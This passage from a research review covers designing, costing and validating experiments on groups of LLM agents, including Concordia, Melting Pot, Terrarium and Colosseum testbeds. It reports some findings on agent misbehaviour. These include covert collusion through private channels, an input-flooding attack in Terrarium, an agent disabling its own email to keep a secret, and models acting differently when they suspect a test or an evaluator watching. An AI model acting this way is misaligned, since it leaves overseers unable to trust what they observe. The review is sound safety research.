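To find out how much such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt one published experiment in eight ways. In the original, 24 agents met in pairs and earned points if both named the same letter. Groups came to share a convention. The versions varied details such as the layout and order of the agents' memories, and each had 20 runs. In the baseline version, 35 per cent of groups settled on the letter M. In six other versions, all reasonable readings of the main text, between 30 and 55 per cent did.

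These differences are small enough to be chance, but 20 runs are too few to detect moderate ones, since the baseline's confidence interval is 18 to 57 per cent. The seventh alternative told the model that it was a player, whereas the original had asked it to predict a player's choice. All 20 groups then settled on M, in about a third of the time. The original paper states this detail, so the result shows the effect of missing an instruction rather than the range of outcomes that the description allows. The rebuilt versions also used a newer model than the original.

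Layout can have large effects in other experiments. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to maximise their payoff, and presented the same character description as prose, a list or a table. With 30 runs of each layout, changing the layout alone moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by 1 point. Thirty runs with one layout and one model can therefore give a precise estimate that does not hold for another layout or model.

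### A plan for a two-condition experiment

A follow-up to Colosseum could test whether secrecy itself makes agents more collusive. It would give two agents in a team of six an extra channel, which only those two can read in one condition and the whole team can read in the other.

1. *Choose one outcome per run.* Here it is the coalition advantage, the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. The team decides in advance how to treat crashed runs and unreadable answers.
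2. *Match the runs.* Each set of tasks and skills is used once in each condition, and every matched pair of runs gets a new set. Differences in difficulty between sets then cancel out.
3. *Set the number of runs.* Suppose a pilot finds that the difference within matched pairs has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the smallest difference worth knowing about is 1 point. A standard calculation gives 34 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level. Naqvi and colleagues advise against basing this number on the effect seen in the pilot, and treat published effects as upper bounds because significant results are more likely to be published.
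4. *Guard against model changes.* The team uses a dated version or an open-weight model, and completes both runs of a pair one after the other in random order. An update midway through the experiment would then affect both conditions about equally.
5. *Analyse the 34 differences.* If secrecy had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The permutation test therefore flips their signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The 68 runs contain 408 agents, but the test has 34 observations.
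6. *Vary the wording and the model.* The team repeats the experiment with at least one other prompt layout and one other model, and reports each result separately.
7. *Publish the details.* These include the full prompts, the memory rules, the code that reads the answers, the dates of the runs and the result of every run, including the failed ones.

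## What software, computing and money does the research need?

The secrecy experiment needs software that can run the same team 68 times, change who can read one channel, and record what happens. Researchers can write this software from scratch or build on a testbed, a reusable environment for comparing agents or methods.

### The parts of a testbed

| Part | What it does | In the secrecy experiment |
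|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Tracks the facts of the world and updates them after each action | Which tasks are open and who has taken the others |
| Turn order | Decides who acts when | Agents talk in turn, then choose tasks |
| Communication channels | Determine who can read each message | Two agents or all six can read the extra channel |
| Memory | Selects what each agent sees of the past | The conversation so far |
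| Tools | Turn an agent's answers into actions | Post a message, take a task |
| Isolation | Stops actions from affecting the outside world | Taking a task only changes a value in the simulation |
| Logging | Records inputs, messages and actions | Every prompt, and the model version that answered it |
| Scoring | Turns the record into an outcome | Coalition advantage |

Any of these parts can affect the result. If agents choose tasks one after another, the later ones can see which tasks are taken. The same team may seem worse at coordinating when all its agents choose at once, because they can then avoid clashes only by talking beforehand.

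Agents are easy to isolate when their tools only change values in a simulation, but much harder to isolate when they have working computers and an internet connection, as the OpenAI incident showed.

Poor logging can limit what an experiment shows. Zheng and colleagues designed SocCogEval's solo-writing control to use as much computation as the conversations, but they could match only the number of model calls because they had not saved token counts from the earlier conversation runs. The two conditions may therefore have involved different amounts of text.

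### Concordia, Melting Pot and Terrarium

Concordia, the platform used for the 2024 contest, borrows the idea of a game master from tabletop role-playing games. The game master, usually a language model, tells the agents what they observe and decides what happens when they act. If an agent tries to bribe a guard, the game master can work out the consequences even though nobody programmed bribery into the simulation.

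Designers can also write parts of the game master as ordinary code. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), the original Concordia paper, describes a component that tracks everyone's location and gives each player only their own. Code can likewise keep exact accounts of money while the model handles conversation. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains how the second version of Concordia builds agents and game masters from the same kinds of reusable components. To find out why an agent negotiates badly, a researcher can replace only its planning component.

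A game master that runs on a model can make mistakes. Google DeepMind's GitHub release notes, *Releases* (2026), mention that some models ended simulations early more often than others. A later version let users stop the model from writing the agents' observations, because the model could leak information. Such a leak could ruin an experiment on secrecy. Researchers who compare agents also need to keep the game master's model fixed, because changing it changes the simulated world too.

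*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) leaves less to a model's judgement. It divides a testbed into agents, an environment, tools, a communication protocol and "blackboards", which are shared message boards. Researchers choose which agents can use each blackboard. They can also give an agent a harmful goal or tamper with messages without changing the other parts.

Terrarium's tasks are constraint problems, such as scheduling meetings for ten agents or running appliances in eight homes. The score shows where the team's result falls between the worst and best possible results. The score is exact, but agents can take only the actions that the designers listed. The same group reused Terrarium and its meeting task to build Colosseum, which studies collusion, and had to add only the software-team and hospital environments.

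Melting Pot predates both and tests reinforcement-learning agents, which move around a two-dimensional map. One aim, according to its page in the Python software catalogue PyPI, *dm-meltingpot*, is to test whether agents interact well with individuals they did not meet in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* points out that each agent's behaviour is part of the other agents' environment, so researchers can create a new test by training new partners, without designing a new world. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios. Language-model agents would need extra software to read the map and turn their answers into moves, but the Concordia contest used a similar idea by placing each entry among unfamiliar players.

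| | Concordia | Melting Pot | Terrarium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides what happens | A language model, code or both | Code | Code |
| Agents act by | Describing or choosing an action | Moving on a map | Calling tools |
| Turn order | One at a time, all at once, or whenever an agent is ready | All at once | A planning phase, then an action phase |
| Best suited to | Open-ended social situations | Reinforcement learning with new partners | Teamwork with a known best result |

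Concordia 2.4.0, released in March 2026, added the option for agents to act whenever they are ready. Melting Pot has changed less, and the newest version in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, also numbered 2.4.0, dates from about the end of 2024. For games with fixed rules, such as poker, researchers can use OpenSpiel, a general collection of games and game-playing algorithms. Google DeepMind's *Releases* describes version 1.6.11 as preparation for OpenSpiel 2.0, alongside work with the Game Arena on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website.

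### Five requirements that conflict

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK research agency ARIA and Google.org invited proposals for research on large groups of agents with different principals. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the lack of realistic, reproducible testbeds as the first major bottleneck. The call excludes toy systems and asks for testbeds that are:

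- scalable, with a realistic number of agents and a suitable variety of tools and knowledge;
- high-fidelity, so that they capture how the most advanced agents behave;
- externally valid, so that researchers can say in which real conditions the results should and should not be trusted;
- safe and secure, so that dangerous group behaviour cannot escape;
- reproducible, so that different teams can compare their methods.

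Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. The most advanced models are usually expensive, so using them for fidelity limits the scale of a study. An agent with a real browser and bank account may behave as it would in ordinary use, but it can do real damage. A saved copy of part of the internet is safer, but it will lack pages the agent would have looked for.

Experiments are easier to reproduce with models that researchers can download and keep unchanged, but these may be less capable than models available only through their developers' services, and so less representative of the systems people use. Records from real deployments would help researchers judge whether their findings hold outside the experiment. If companies cannot publish their customers' messages, however, other teams cannot repeat the work.

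Existing systems show the same conflicts. Terrarium is isolated and easy to rerun, but its first experiments used at most ten agents and fairly simple tasks. Moltbook has far more agents and a real audience, but researchers cannot rerun it. The funders therefore also invited partial solutions, such as logging tools that work across testbeds and small models that can substitute for advanced ones.

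### What a run costs

In SocCogEval, the eight agents form four pairs in each round, and each pair exchanges six messages. Over 30 rounds, this takes 4 × 6 × 30 = 720 calls to the model. Each agent also updates its memory once per round, which adds 8 × 30 = 240 calls. A run with conversation therefore needs 960 calls, plus those for the questionnaires.

The main experiment had 56 runs, 40 of them with conversation, and took about 90 hours of computing on H200s, a type of data-centre chip. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that would cost $270. Colosseum's experiments covered 19 models and cost about $2,000. Nakamura and colleagues report that most of this was for input tokens, the text the models read.

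Input dominates because agents reread old messages. Suppose *n* agents share one channel, and in each round every agent reads the whole conversation and adds a message of *k* tokens. By round *t*, the conversation contains about *nkt* tokens. All *n* agents read it, so that round uses *n*²*kt* input tokens. Adding up *T* rounds gives approximately

input tokens = *n*²*kT*² / 2

With 8 agents, 200-token messages and 30 rounds, the agents read about 5.8 million tokens, 120 times the 48,000 (8 × 200 × 30) they write. With 80 agents, the input grows a hundredfold to 576 million tokens, because there are ten times as many readers and ten times as many messages. Ten times as many runs with 8 agents would cost only ten times as much and would usually be more informative.

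This formula overestimates the cost of SocCogEval because the agents talk in pairs and do not read everyone's messages. Dividing a group into smaller channels saves money in any testbed, but it also changes how quickly information can spread.

Long messages from one agent also increase the cost of running every agent that reads them. In a security test of Terrarium, an attacker filled the other agents' inputs until the model's service returned an error. The attack succeeded in all 30 runs and cost a fraction of what the agents' task cost.

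### Caching, summaries and smaller models

Prices differ greatly between models. The table compares the cost of one run under four methods, using example prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In these calculations, cached input costs a tenth of the usual price, each agent rewrites a 1,000-token summary every round, and the smaller model costs a tenth as much as the larger one.

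| Method | 8 agents, 30 rounds | 80 agents, 30 rounds | 8 agents, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread everything | $12 | $1,157 | $1,157 |
| Reread everything, with caching | $2 | $189 | $127 |
| Read a summary and the latest messages | $5 | $192 | $54 |
| Reread everything, with a smaller model | $1 | $116 | $116 |

With caching, the provider stores its calculations for the beginning of an input and charges less when the next input begins with the same text. The agent still reads the same text, so caching should not change its behaviour. But if the scaffold puts the current time or a new selection of memories at the top of each prompt, most of the saving disappears. Moving that material to the end would restore the saving, but the change in layout can strongly affect how some models behave. Researchers should therefore choose the layout before the experiment and use it in every condition.

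Summaries save the most money in long runs, because the cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of the square of that number. In the shortest runs in the table, summaries are more expensive than caching because of the cost of writing them. Summaries can also leave out past moves that some strategies depend on.

An exploratory check in SocCogEval suggests that the form of an agent's memory can affect personality drift. The agents normally kept structured notes on their conversations. Zheng and colleagues replaced these notes with word-for-word excerpts and compared the agents with copies that had neither a brief nor a conversation. The difference in drift between the agents and the copies rose from 0.49 to 1.71 in one scenario and from 0.65 to 0.96 in the other. This is weak evidence because the check had only three runs per condition. Its 12 runs took about 76 chip-hours,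 compared with 90 for the 56 main runs. The extra time per run could come from longer inputs or from the way the server scheduled the calls.

The 2026 call suggests using smaller, distilled models in place of advanced ones. A distilled model is trained to imitate a larger model's answers. It may imitate ordinary answers well but fail at tasks the larger model can do. In Terrarium, GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of three models tested, often left decisions unmade. Nakamura and colleagues excluded those incomplete runs from the scores. In the remaining runs of the home-energy task, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 77 out of 100, while the two larger models averaged 66 and 65. Scores varied a lot between runs, so this lead could be chance, but excluding the failures could also have made the small model look better than it was.

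Rare behaviour is a particular problem because it is more likely to appear at least once in a large group. Suppose an advanced agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, and its smaller substitute has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Both would look almost perfectly safe when tested alone. In a group of 1,000 independent agents, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent with the advanced agents and 10 per cent with the substitutes.

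Researchers can check whether a small model is a good substitute for an advanced one by running each in small groups and changing the same factor, such as whether agents have a private channel. If the change affects the two models differently, the small model is a poor substitute for that question. Similar effects in groups of eight would be encouraging but would not establish that groups of 80 also behave alike. A large simulation could include some advanced agents as a further check.

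### Engineering, reading and upkeep

For small experiments, people's time can easily cost more than the models. The United Nations University offers a tool that builds Concordia simulations from an online form. The university says that, without the tool, standard examples with two to four agents take 1,100 to 1,300 lines of code, and scenarios with large sets of characters take more than 7,000. These figures help to promote the tool, and a simple game would need less code. But researchers who don't use the tool might also have to build some of its other features themselves. By default, it saves partial results every five steps and stops a simulation that has made no progress for ten minutes.

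Reading the results takes time too. The agents in the eight-agent example write 48,000 tokens per run, or about 36,000 words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need two and a half hours to read them. Reading all 68 runs of a two-condition experiment would take 170 hours and cost $5,100 at $30 an hour, compared with $816 for the models at the example prices. A language model could read the same transcripts once for about $7, but people would still have to check a sample of its judgements, as people did in Colosseum.

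Testbeds also need maintenance, partly because the models and the services that run them change. In August 2025, Concordia's developers set the temperature to 1.0 for all OpenAI models because GPT-5 crashed at any other value. In January 2026, they raised the library's default temperature from 0.5 to 1.0. A team that relied on the default and updated Concordia halfway through an experiment would have made its later runs more random without changing its own code.

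Some software faults produce plausible results instead of a crash. An earlier version of Concordia treated identical actions in different rounds as duplicates and dropped them, so the game master could use out-of-date information. An agent that cooperates every round repeats the same action, so this bug could have affected repeated social dilemmas. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, one scenario used the wrong computer-controlled player, and another was an exact copy of a different scenario. The developers listed both faults in June 2024 and later corrected them.

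Coding agents may make some of this work cheaper. Recent versions of Concordia include instructions that help coding agents analyse its logs. But the Melting Pot scenario with the wrong player still ran, so tests that looked only for crashes would have missed the mistake. Someone had to notice that it wasn't the scenario the designers intended.

### Grants

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes a June call offering up to $10 million in total. The deadline was 8 August, and the funders expected to announce the awards in autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes two tiers of grants for projects lasting one to two years. The lower tier offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects, pilot studies or narrow technical questions, and the upper tier offers $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative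 work. The full $10 million would fund ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000.

Applicants can budget for staff, doctoral students, equipment and cloud computing. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, such as a university's administration, to 10 per cent of the award. It pays for longer projects one year at a time, depending on progress, but can pay earlier if a university needs the money before hiring a researcher. Companies can take part but cannot lead a project, and independent researchers need a non-profit organisation to manage the award.

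Earlier grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation ranged from £10,000 to $500,000 in a list last updated in December 2024.

| Project | Grant | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and extending methods for influencing how other agents learn | £10,000 | 2023 |
| Melting Pot contest | $134,175 | 2023–2024 |
| Cooperative norms among agents, including work on GovSim | $293,574 | 2024–2026 |
| Measuring cooperation among competing AI systems | $347,424 | 2024–2026 |
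| Cooperation and negotiation in language models | $450,000 | 2023–2025 |
| A new research lab at Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 | 2021–2025 |

The smallest project shows that a little money can be useful when researchers build on existing software. The contest had a prize pool of $10,000, less than a tenth the size of its grant, and attracted 672 entries from 117 teams. Related work remade some Melting Pot scenarios to need less computing, so that more teams could afford to use them.

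A two-year grant of $300,000 would leave $30,000 for models, human readers and everything else if indirect costs were $30,000 and one researcher cost $120,000 a year. The eight-agent experiment with 68 runs would fit easily, at $816 for the models. With 80 agents that reread everything, the same experiment would cost about $79,000, well over the budget. Caching would reduce this to about $13,000.

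Falling model prices will reduce that part of the budget. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied here, running the $79,000 experiment a year later would cost about $6,000. Cheaper models would not reduce the researcher's salary or the cost of reading transcripts, recruiting human players or keeping dangerous agents isolated.

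The saving is also smaller for researchers who want larger groups or the newest models. If every agent rereads everything, the cost grows with the square of the number of agents, so a 13-fold fall in price allows a group only about 3.6 times as large on the same budget. Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of performance. A team gets the full saving if it repeats last year's experiment on an equally capable model, but it may save little or nothing if it moves to the most advanced model each year.

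## Do results from simplified tests predict behaviour in deployment?

Simple games cost little to run, so researchers can repeat them hundreds of times. They can also control everything the agents see. But the results may not hold outside the experiment (low external validity). None of the studies below follows the same agents from a game into real use, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from comparing a simple experiment with a more realistic one.

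### Tilli's case against toy games

Cecilia Elena Tilli makes the case against such games in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is useful for illustrating how cooperation can fail. But she argues that when current models cooperate in it, this is weak evidence that agents will cooperate in real situations, for five reasons:

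- The games are too simple to generalise from, while complex ones make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Agents' behaviour shifts with wording that has nothing to do with the game.
- Famous games probably appear in the training data, so models may repeat what they have read.
- Agents may pursue goals too poorly for "cooperation" to reflect any strategy, which could give false reassurance.
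- Models may recognise a test and behave differently.

The games remain simple even when the models improve. A game with two moves cannot produce a failure like that of the agent Ash, which disabled its own email program while trying to keep a secret. The other four points depend on the models, so newer evidence could weaken them.

### The same game in different words

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) gives a strict definition of a change in wording. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be a player's payoff when the two players choose moves *a* and *b*. A new description renames the moves *a*′ and *b*′ and has payoffs *u*′. It is payoff-equivalent if, for each player and every pair of moves,

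*u*′(*a*′, *b*′) = *u*(*a*, *b*)

A player who cares only about payoffs should then choose the same move under either description.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two wordings of the same vote between options A and B. Voters who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die if they make up less than half of the voters. The first wording says that A is safe and warns that B may be fatal. The second says that everyone survives if most people choose B, and that those who chose B die if most choose A. Models chose B in 4.3 per cent of answers to the first wording and 68.8 per cent of answers to the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models' share of B answers rose only from 25 to 35 per cent.

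The two versions have the same rules except in an exact tie, but each leaves something for the reader to work out. The second never says outright that A is safe. Some of the difference may therefore come from models failing to think through the rules, especially as the prompts asked for only a single letter. B is also not clearly the cooperative choice, because everyone survives if everyone picks A.

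*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma was multiplied by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Under standard game theory, this shouldn't change how players act, just as quoting prices in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which product is cheaper. Five commercial models played 10,000 games against copies of themselves.

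| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Han and colleagues used a permutation test because the gap between the highest and lowest rates is always positive, even if scale has no effect. All five gaps were larger than chance would explain. Most of the change came at the smallest scales, where the payoffs were decimals such as 0.02, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of how they are written.

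The same experiment shows that a one-line instruction can be unreliable. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative", at every scale. The game is presented as a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" might have suggested helping the police. But that would not explain why Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern only at the two smallest scales, and cooperated more when told "You are cooperative" at larger ones.

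Not every change to a test affects the results. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 small open-weight models through five classic experiments, varying both presentation and content. Changes that gave the agents no new information, such as presenting a character description as a table instead of a sentence, had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as a selfish character description, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. But one of the presentation changes, listing the two moves in the opposite order, lowered the cooperation rate of Qwen3-14B by 58 percentage points. Researchers cannot tell in advance which harmless-looking change will matter, and the results for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20 show that the problem is not confined to small or old models.

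### Remembered games

Bin Tareaf tested whether models play from memory by altering famous games so that the well-known behaviour was no longer a good strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both normally get nothing. People often reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, a player who rejects gets 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earns more than accepting it.

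R1-Distill, the only one of the 12 models trained for reasoning, was also the only one to set the right threshold for accepting offers. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. It used the threshold people usually use instead of the one the new rules required. In an altered prisoner's dilemma, the same model cooperated in the first nine rounds of every game but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting at the end is a familiar strategy in the original game, but it made no sense in this version because cooperating always gave the higher payoff.

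These results are good evidence that some models reproduce remembered patterns. They also suggest that reasoning models might be less prone to doing this, but the evidence for that comes from a single small model.

### Are the agents strategic enough?

Other models in the altered ultimatum game seemed to have no strategy. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. Tilli worries about mistakes like calling this behaviour generous or cooperative.

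This objection is much weaker for the best models of 2026. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models on games for which researchers could compute an exact equilibrium. In 99 per cent of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose a move that the equilibrium strategy could not improve on, and leading models broke even against that strategy. On the hardest third of the games, most leading models other than GPT-6 Astra fell to between 87 and 95 per cent. If a model this skilled cooperates in a simple dilemma, it probably has not overlooked the gain from defecting.

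But skill in these games may not carry over to every setting. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes poor play to gaps between what a model observes, what it believes about its opponent and what it does. A model with such a gap could correctly predict that its opponent will defect, then fail to act on the prediction. Experimenters can check for this by asking the model for its prediction as well as its move.

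According to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, agents that learn from their opponents' moves and respond well should come closer to equilibrium play as a game continues. A short experiment may therefore end before their behaviour has settled.

### Recognising the experiment

Test recognition is at least as much of a problem with newer models, and may be worse. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of human social behaviour, gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked what the study was testing. The models answered correctly 65 per cent of the time. The figure was 84 per cent for strategic games and social dilemmas, and 25 per cent for open-ended agent societies, so the simplest designs were generally the easiest to recognise.

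An earlier round with older models gave 51 per cent. The audit attributes the rise to greater capability, but the earlier round covered a pilot set of 39 papers, so some of the difference may come from the choice of studies.

A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think about it during play, or may think about it without acting on it. Bin Tareaf found that whether a model could name a game did not predict how it played. An agent in real use might recognise a prisoner's dilemma without believing it was being tested. Clearer evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from larger models. Claude Opus 5, for instance, accepted an unfair private channel far less often when its prompt mentioned that an evaluator could inspect the decision.

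### Measuring properties instead

Tilli proposes two steps for studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to cooperate. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has a property, and separately find out how that property changes the results when agents interact. She lists 27 properties in five groups.

| Group | Example | What a test would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Positional preferences | Does the agent want to end up ahead of others, even at a cost? |
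| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind | Can it work out what others want and predict how they will respond? |
| Communication and commitments | Trustworthiness | Does it keep promises when breaking them would pay? |
| Norms | Third-party sanctioning | Does it act against agents that break the rules? |
| Strategy | Exploitability | How easily can others take advantage of it? |

The effects of each property depend on the situation, so the list does not sort properties into good and bad. Focusing on one property lets researchers test it with many different tasks, so that one oddly worded prompt or a game the model has memorised has less influence on the overall result. Some of those tasks may also be harder for models to recognise as tests. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later workshop version, adds a distinction between properties that researchers can observe in a single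 agent and those that appear only when it interacts with others.

For theory of mind, researchers could first measure how often an agent correctly predicts what others will do across several unrelated tasks. The agent might read another player's program, follow a negotiation or guess which file a colleague will edit next.

In the second step, they would vary the ability and see what changes. Suppose cooperating earns 4 points if the partner also cooperates and 0 if not, while defecting always earns 3. Half the partners always cooperate and half always defect. An agent that can tell them apart cooperates with the first half and defects against the rest, for an average of 3.5. An agent that can't tell them apart should always defect and earn 3, because cooperating would earn only 2 on average. Here the ability produces more cooperation. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, it would not change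 a selfish agent's choice, because defecting pays more whatever the partner does.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tried something close to the second step by adding a prompt designed to make agents reason about each other's minds. In six economic games, the prompt moved play towards the best outcome for the group by 3.5% of the distance between selfish equilibrium play and that outcome. When the same models worked in teams on scientific reports, it raised the reports' completeness by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1 and had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality.

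The prompt may not have changed the ability itself. A full test would check whether agents given the prompt also made better predictions. Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that models can answer questions about what others think but cannot use that knowledge in a complex task. If so, "theory of mind" covers at least two abilities, and a question-and-answer test measures the less useful one.

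This is an example of Tilli's main worry about her own proposal. She asks whether past work would become obsolete if researchers had neglected, misunderstood or badly defined an important property. As a safeguard, she suggests predicting how a group of agents with known properties will behave, then running a simulation to check the prediction.

### Do economic games predict teamwork?

Kumar and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether play in simple games predicts performance in more realistic work. They tested 41 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. In each game, ten copies of a model played five rounds in two groups of five, and the researchers repeated this 50 times.

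The same models then worked on data-analysis problems in ecology, medicine, geography and the detection of faulty sensor readings. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence, each building on the previous team's output, and all four shared one computing budget. The study included 17,388 of these runs. A language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

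The table shows how a score changes when a model's behaviour in one game is one standard deviation higher, with its behaviour in the other games and several measures of general ability held constant.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions towards avoiding a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
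| Tokens withdrawn to invest in the group's product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Amount taken from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Amount taken when players can fine each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributions to the group's pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues found that models' behaviour in games was associated with their scores in science runs, but the results don't show that more cooperative models do better. Models that contributed more to their group's pool wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort wrote reports that were only 0.019 more accurate. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cooperative behaviour in games predicts teamwork and could be used to screen models quickly. One pass through all six games took 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run.

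The two largest numbers in the table are also hard to interpret. Taking more from a shared resource goes with much higher quality, while taking more when fines are possible goes with much lower quality. Large opposite effects often appear when two measures are too similar for a regression to separate. For a model one standard deviation higher on both, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a gain of 0.13 in quality.

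Token withdrawal, which the study treats as a sign of weak cooperation, is the only behaviour that has the same direction of relationship with all three scores. But in that game, players have to withdraw tokens to make the product work. By the game's formula, the groups fail if everyone withdraws 5 of a possible 10 tokens and succeed if everyone withdraws 6. A low average withdrawal could therefore mean that players showed restraint or that the group produced nothing.

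The study's margins of error are also probably too narrow. Game behaviour varies only between the 41 models, but the published equation treats 3,473 combinations of model and condition as separate observations, with no allowance for other differences between models. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as associations, since an unmeasured ability could affect both game behaviour and the reports. A stronger test would use the games to predict how a new set of models will rank as teams. Even that result would provide little evidence about agents with conflicting principals, because the teams all shared one goal.

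### The PIMMUR principles

Researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people face a similar problem and have tested it more directly by rerunning earlier experiments with changes. *The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six conditions for such work. The last column gives the share of studies that met each condition, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Met |
|---|---|---|
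| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to summaries the researchers wrote | 93% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 84% |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is testing | 38% |
| Realism | The researchers compare results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36% |

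Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six criteria. The team then reran five experiments with the faults removed, and four of the results weakened or changed.

- *False news.* The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that sentence, the share who believed a false story fell from 56 to 33 per cent.
- *Friends and enemies.* A classic theory holds that people tend to befriend their enemies' enemies. Groups fitted the theory 61 per cent of the time when agents saw a list of who liked whom, and 34 per cent when they had to work it out from conversation.
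- *Passing on a message.* Messages changed faster along a chain of agents once the prompt stopped asking for accuracy.
- *Following the crowd.* Agents switched to the majority's answer less often when they learned others' views through discussion instead of a headcount.
- *Making friends.* A few agents still gathered most of the connections when the team hid how many friends each one had. This result held, though the rerun used 300 agents instead of 2,500.

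The team chose experiments that broke at least one principle and had public code, so the results do not show what share of the field would fail. Some reruns also changed several things at once.

The audit states that its principles do not apply to studies of machine groups for their own sake. These studies do not need realism in the audit's sense, because their agents do not stand in for people. Using identical copies of an agent may be a fault in a simulated village, but companies do deploy agents this way. Likewise, showing agents a list of friends and enemies may be a good model of a marketplace that displays ratings.

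If a prompt tells agents to be biased and they are, the experiment has shown that they follow instructions. That result is useful if the people deploying agents give the same instruction, as some surely will when they tell an agent to maximise profit. Researchers who study AI agents should therefore ask whether their prompts resemble the ones people will use, even if those aren't neutral.

### Comparisons with human groups

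A match between group totals can hide large differences in individual behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In both the human and the agent groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. On a regular grid, people cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average and agents 29 per cent. The researchers had tried nine models and kept the one closest to the human data, which partly explains this rough agreement.

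Cooperation rates on the grid varied more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, than among agents, with 7. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, whereas agents on the grid that had just defected were less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the figures closer to the human ones but did not correct this response to neighbours.

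Two groups with the same average cooperation rate can respond differently to the same intervention. Suppose both cooperate 40 per cent of the time. In the first, every member cooperates in 40 per cent of rounds, while in the second, 40 per cent of members always cooperate and the rest never do. Expelling the least cooperative members would greatly raise the cooperation rate in the second group, but it wouldn't change the rate in the first because all its members cooperate equally often.

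Bin Tareaf found a similar split between early and late behaviour. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, 8 of 11 models contributed about as much as people at the start, but none did at the end. The option to punish others, which raises contributions among people, lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared. The models were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that rules which work for people will work for agents.

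AI agents studied for their own sake need not resemble people. Checking a simple test against deployment should still include comparing how agents respond to each other's actions, as well as how often they cooperate. If agents cooperate equally often in both settings but respond differently to a partner's defection, the test may predict the current average cooperation rate but mislead about what happens after a rule changes.

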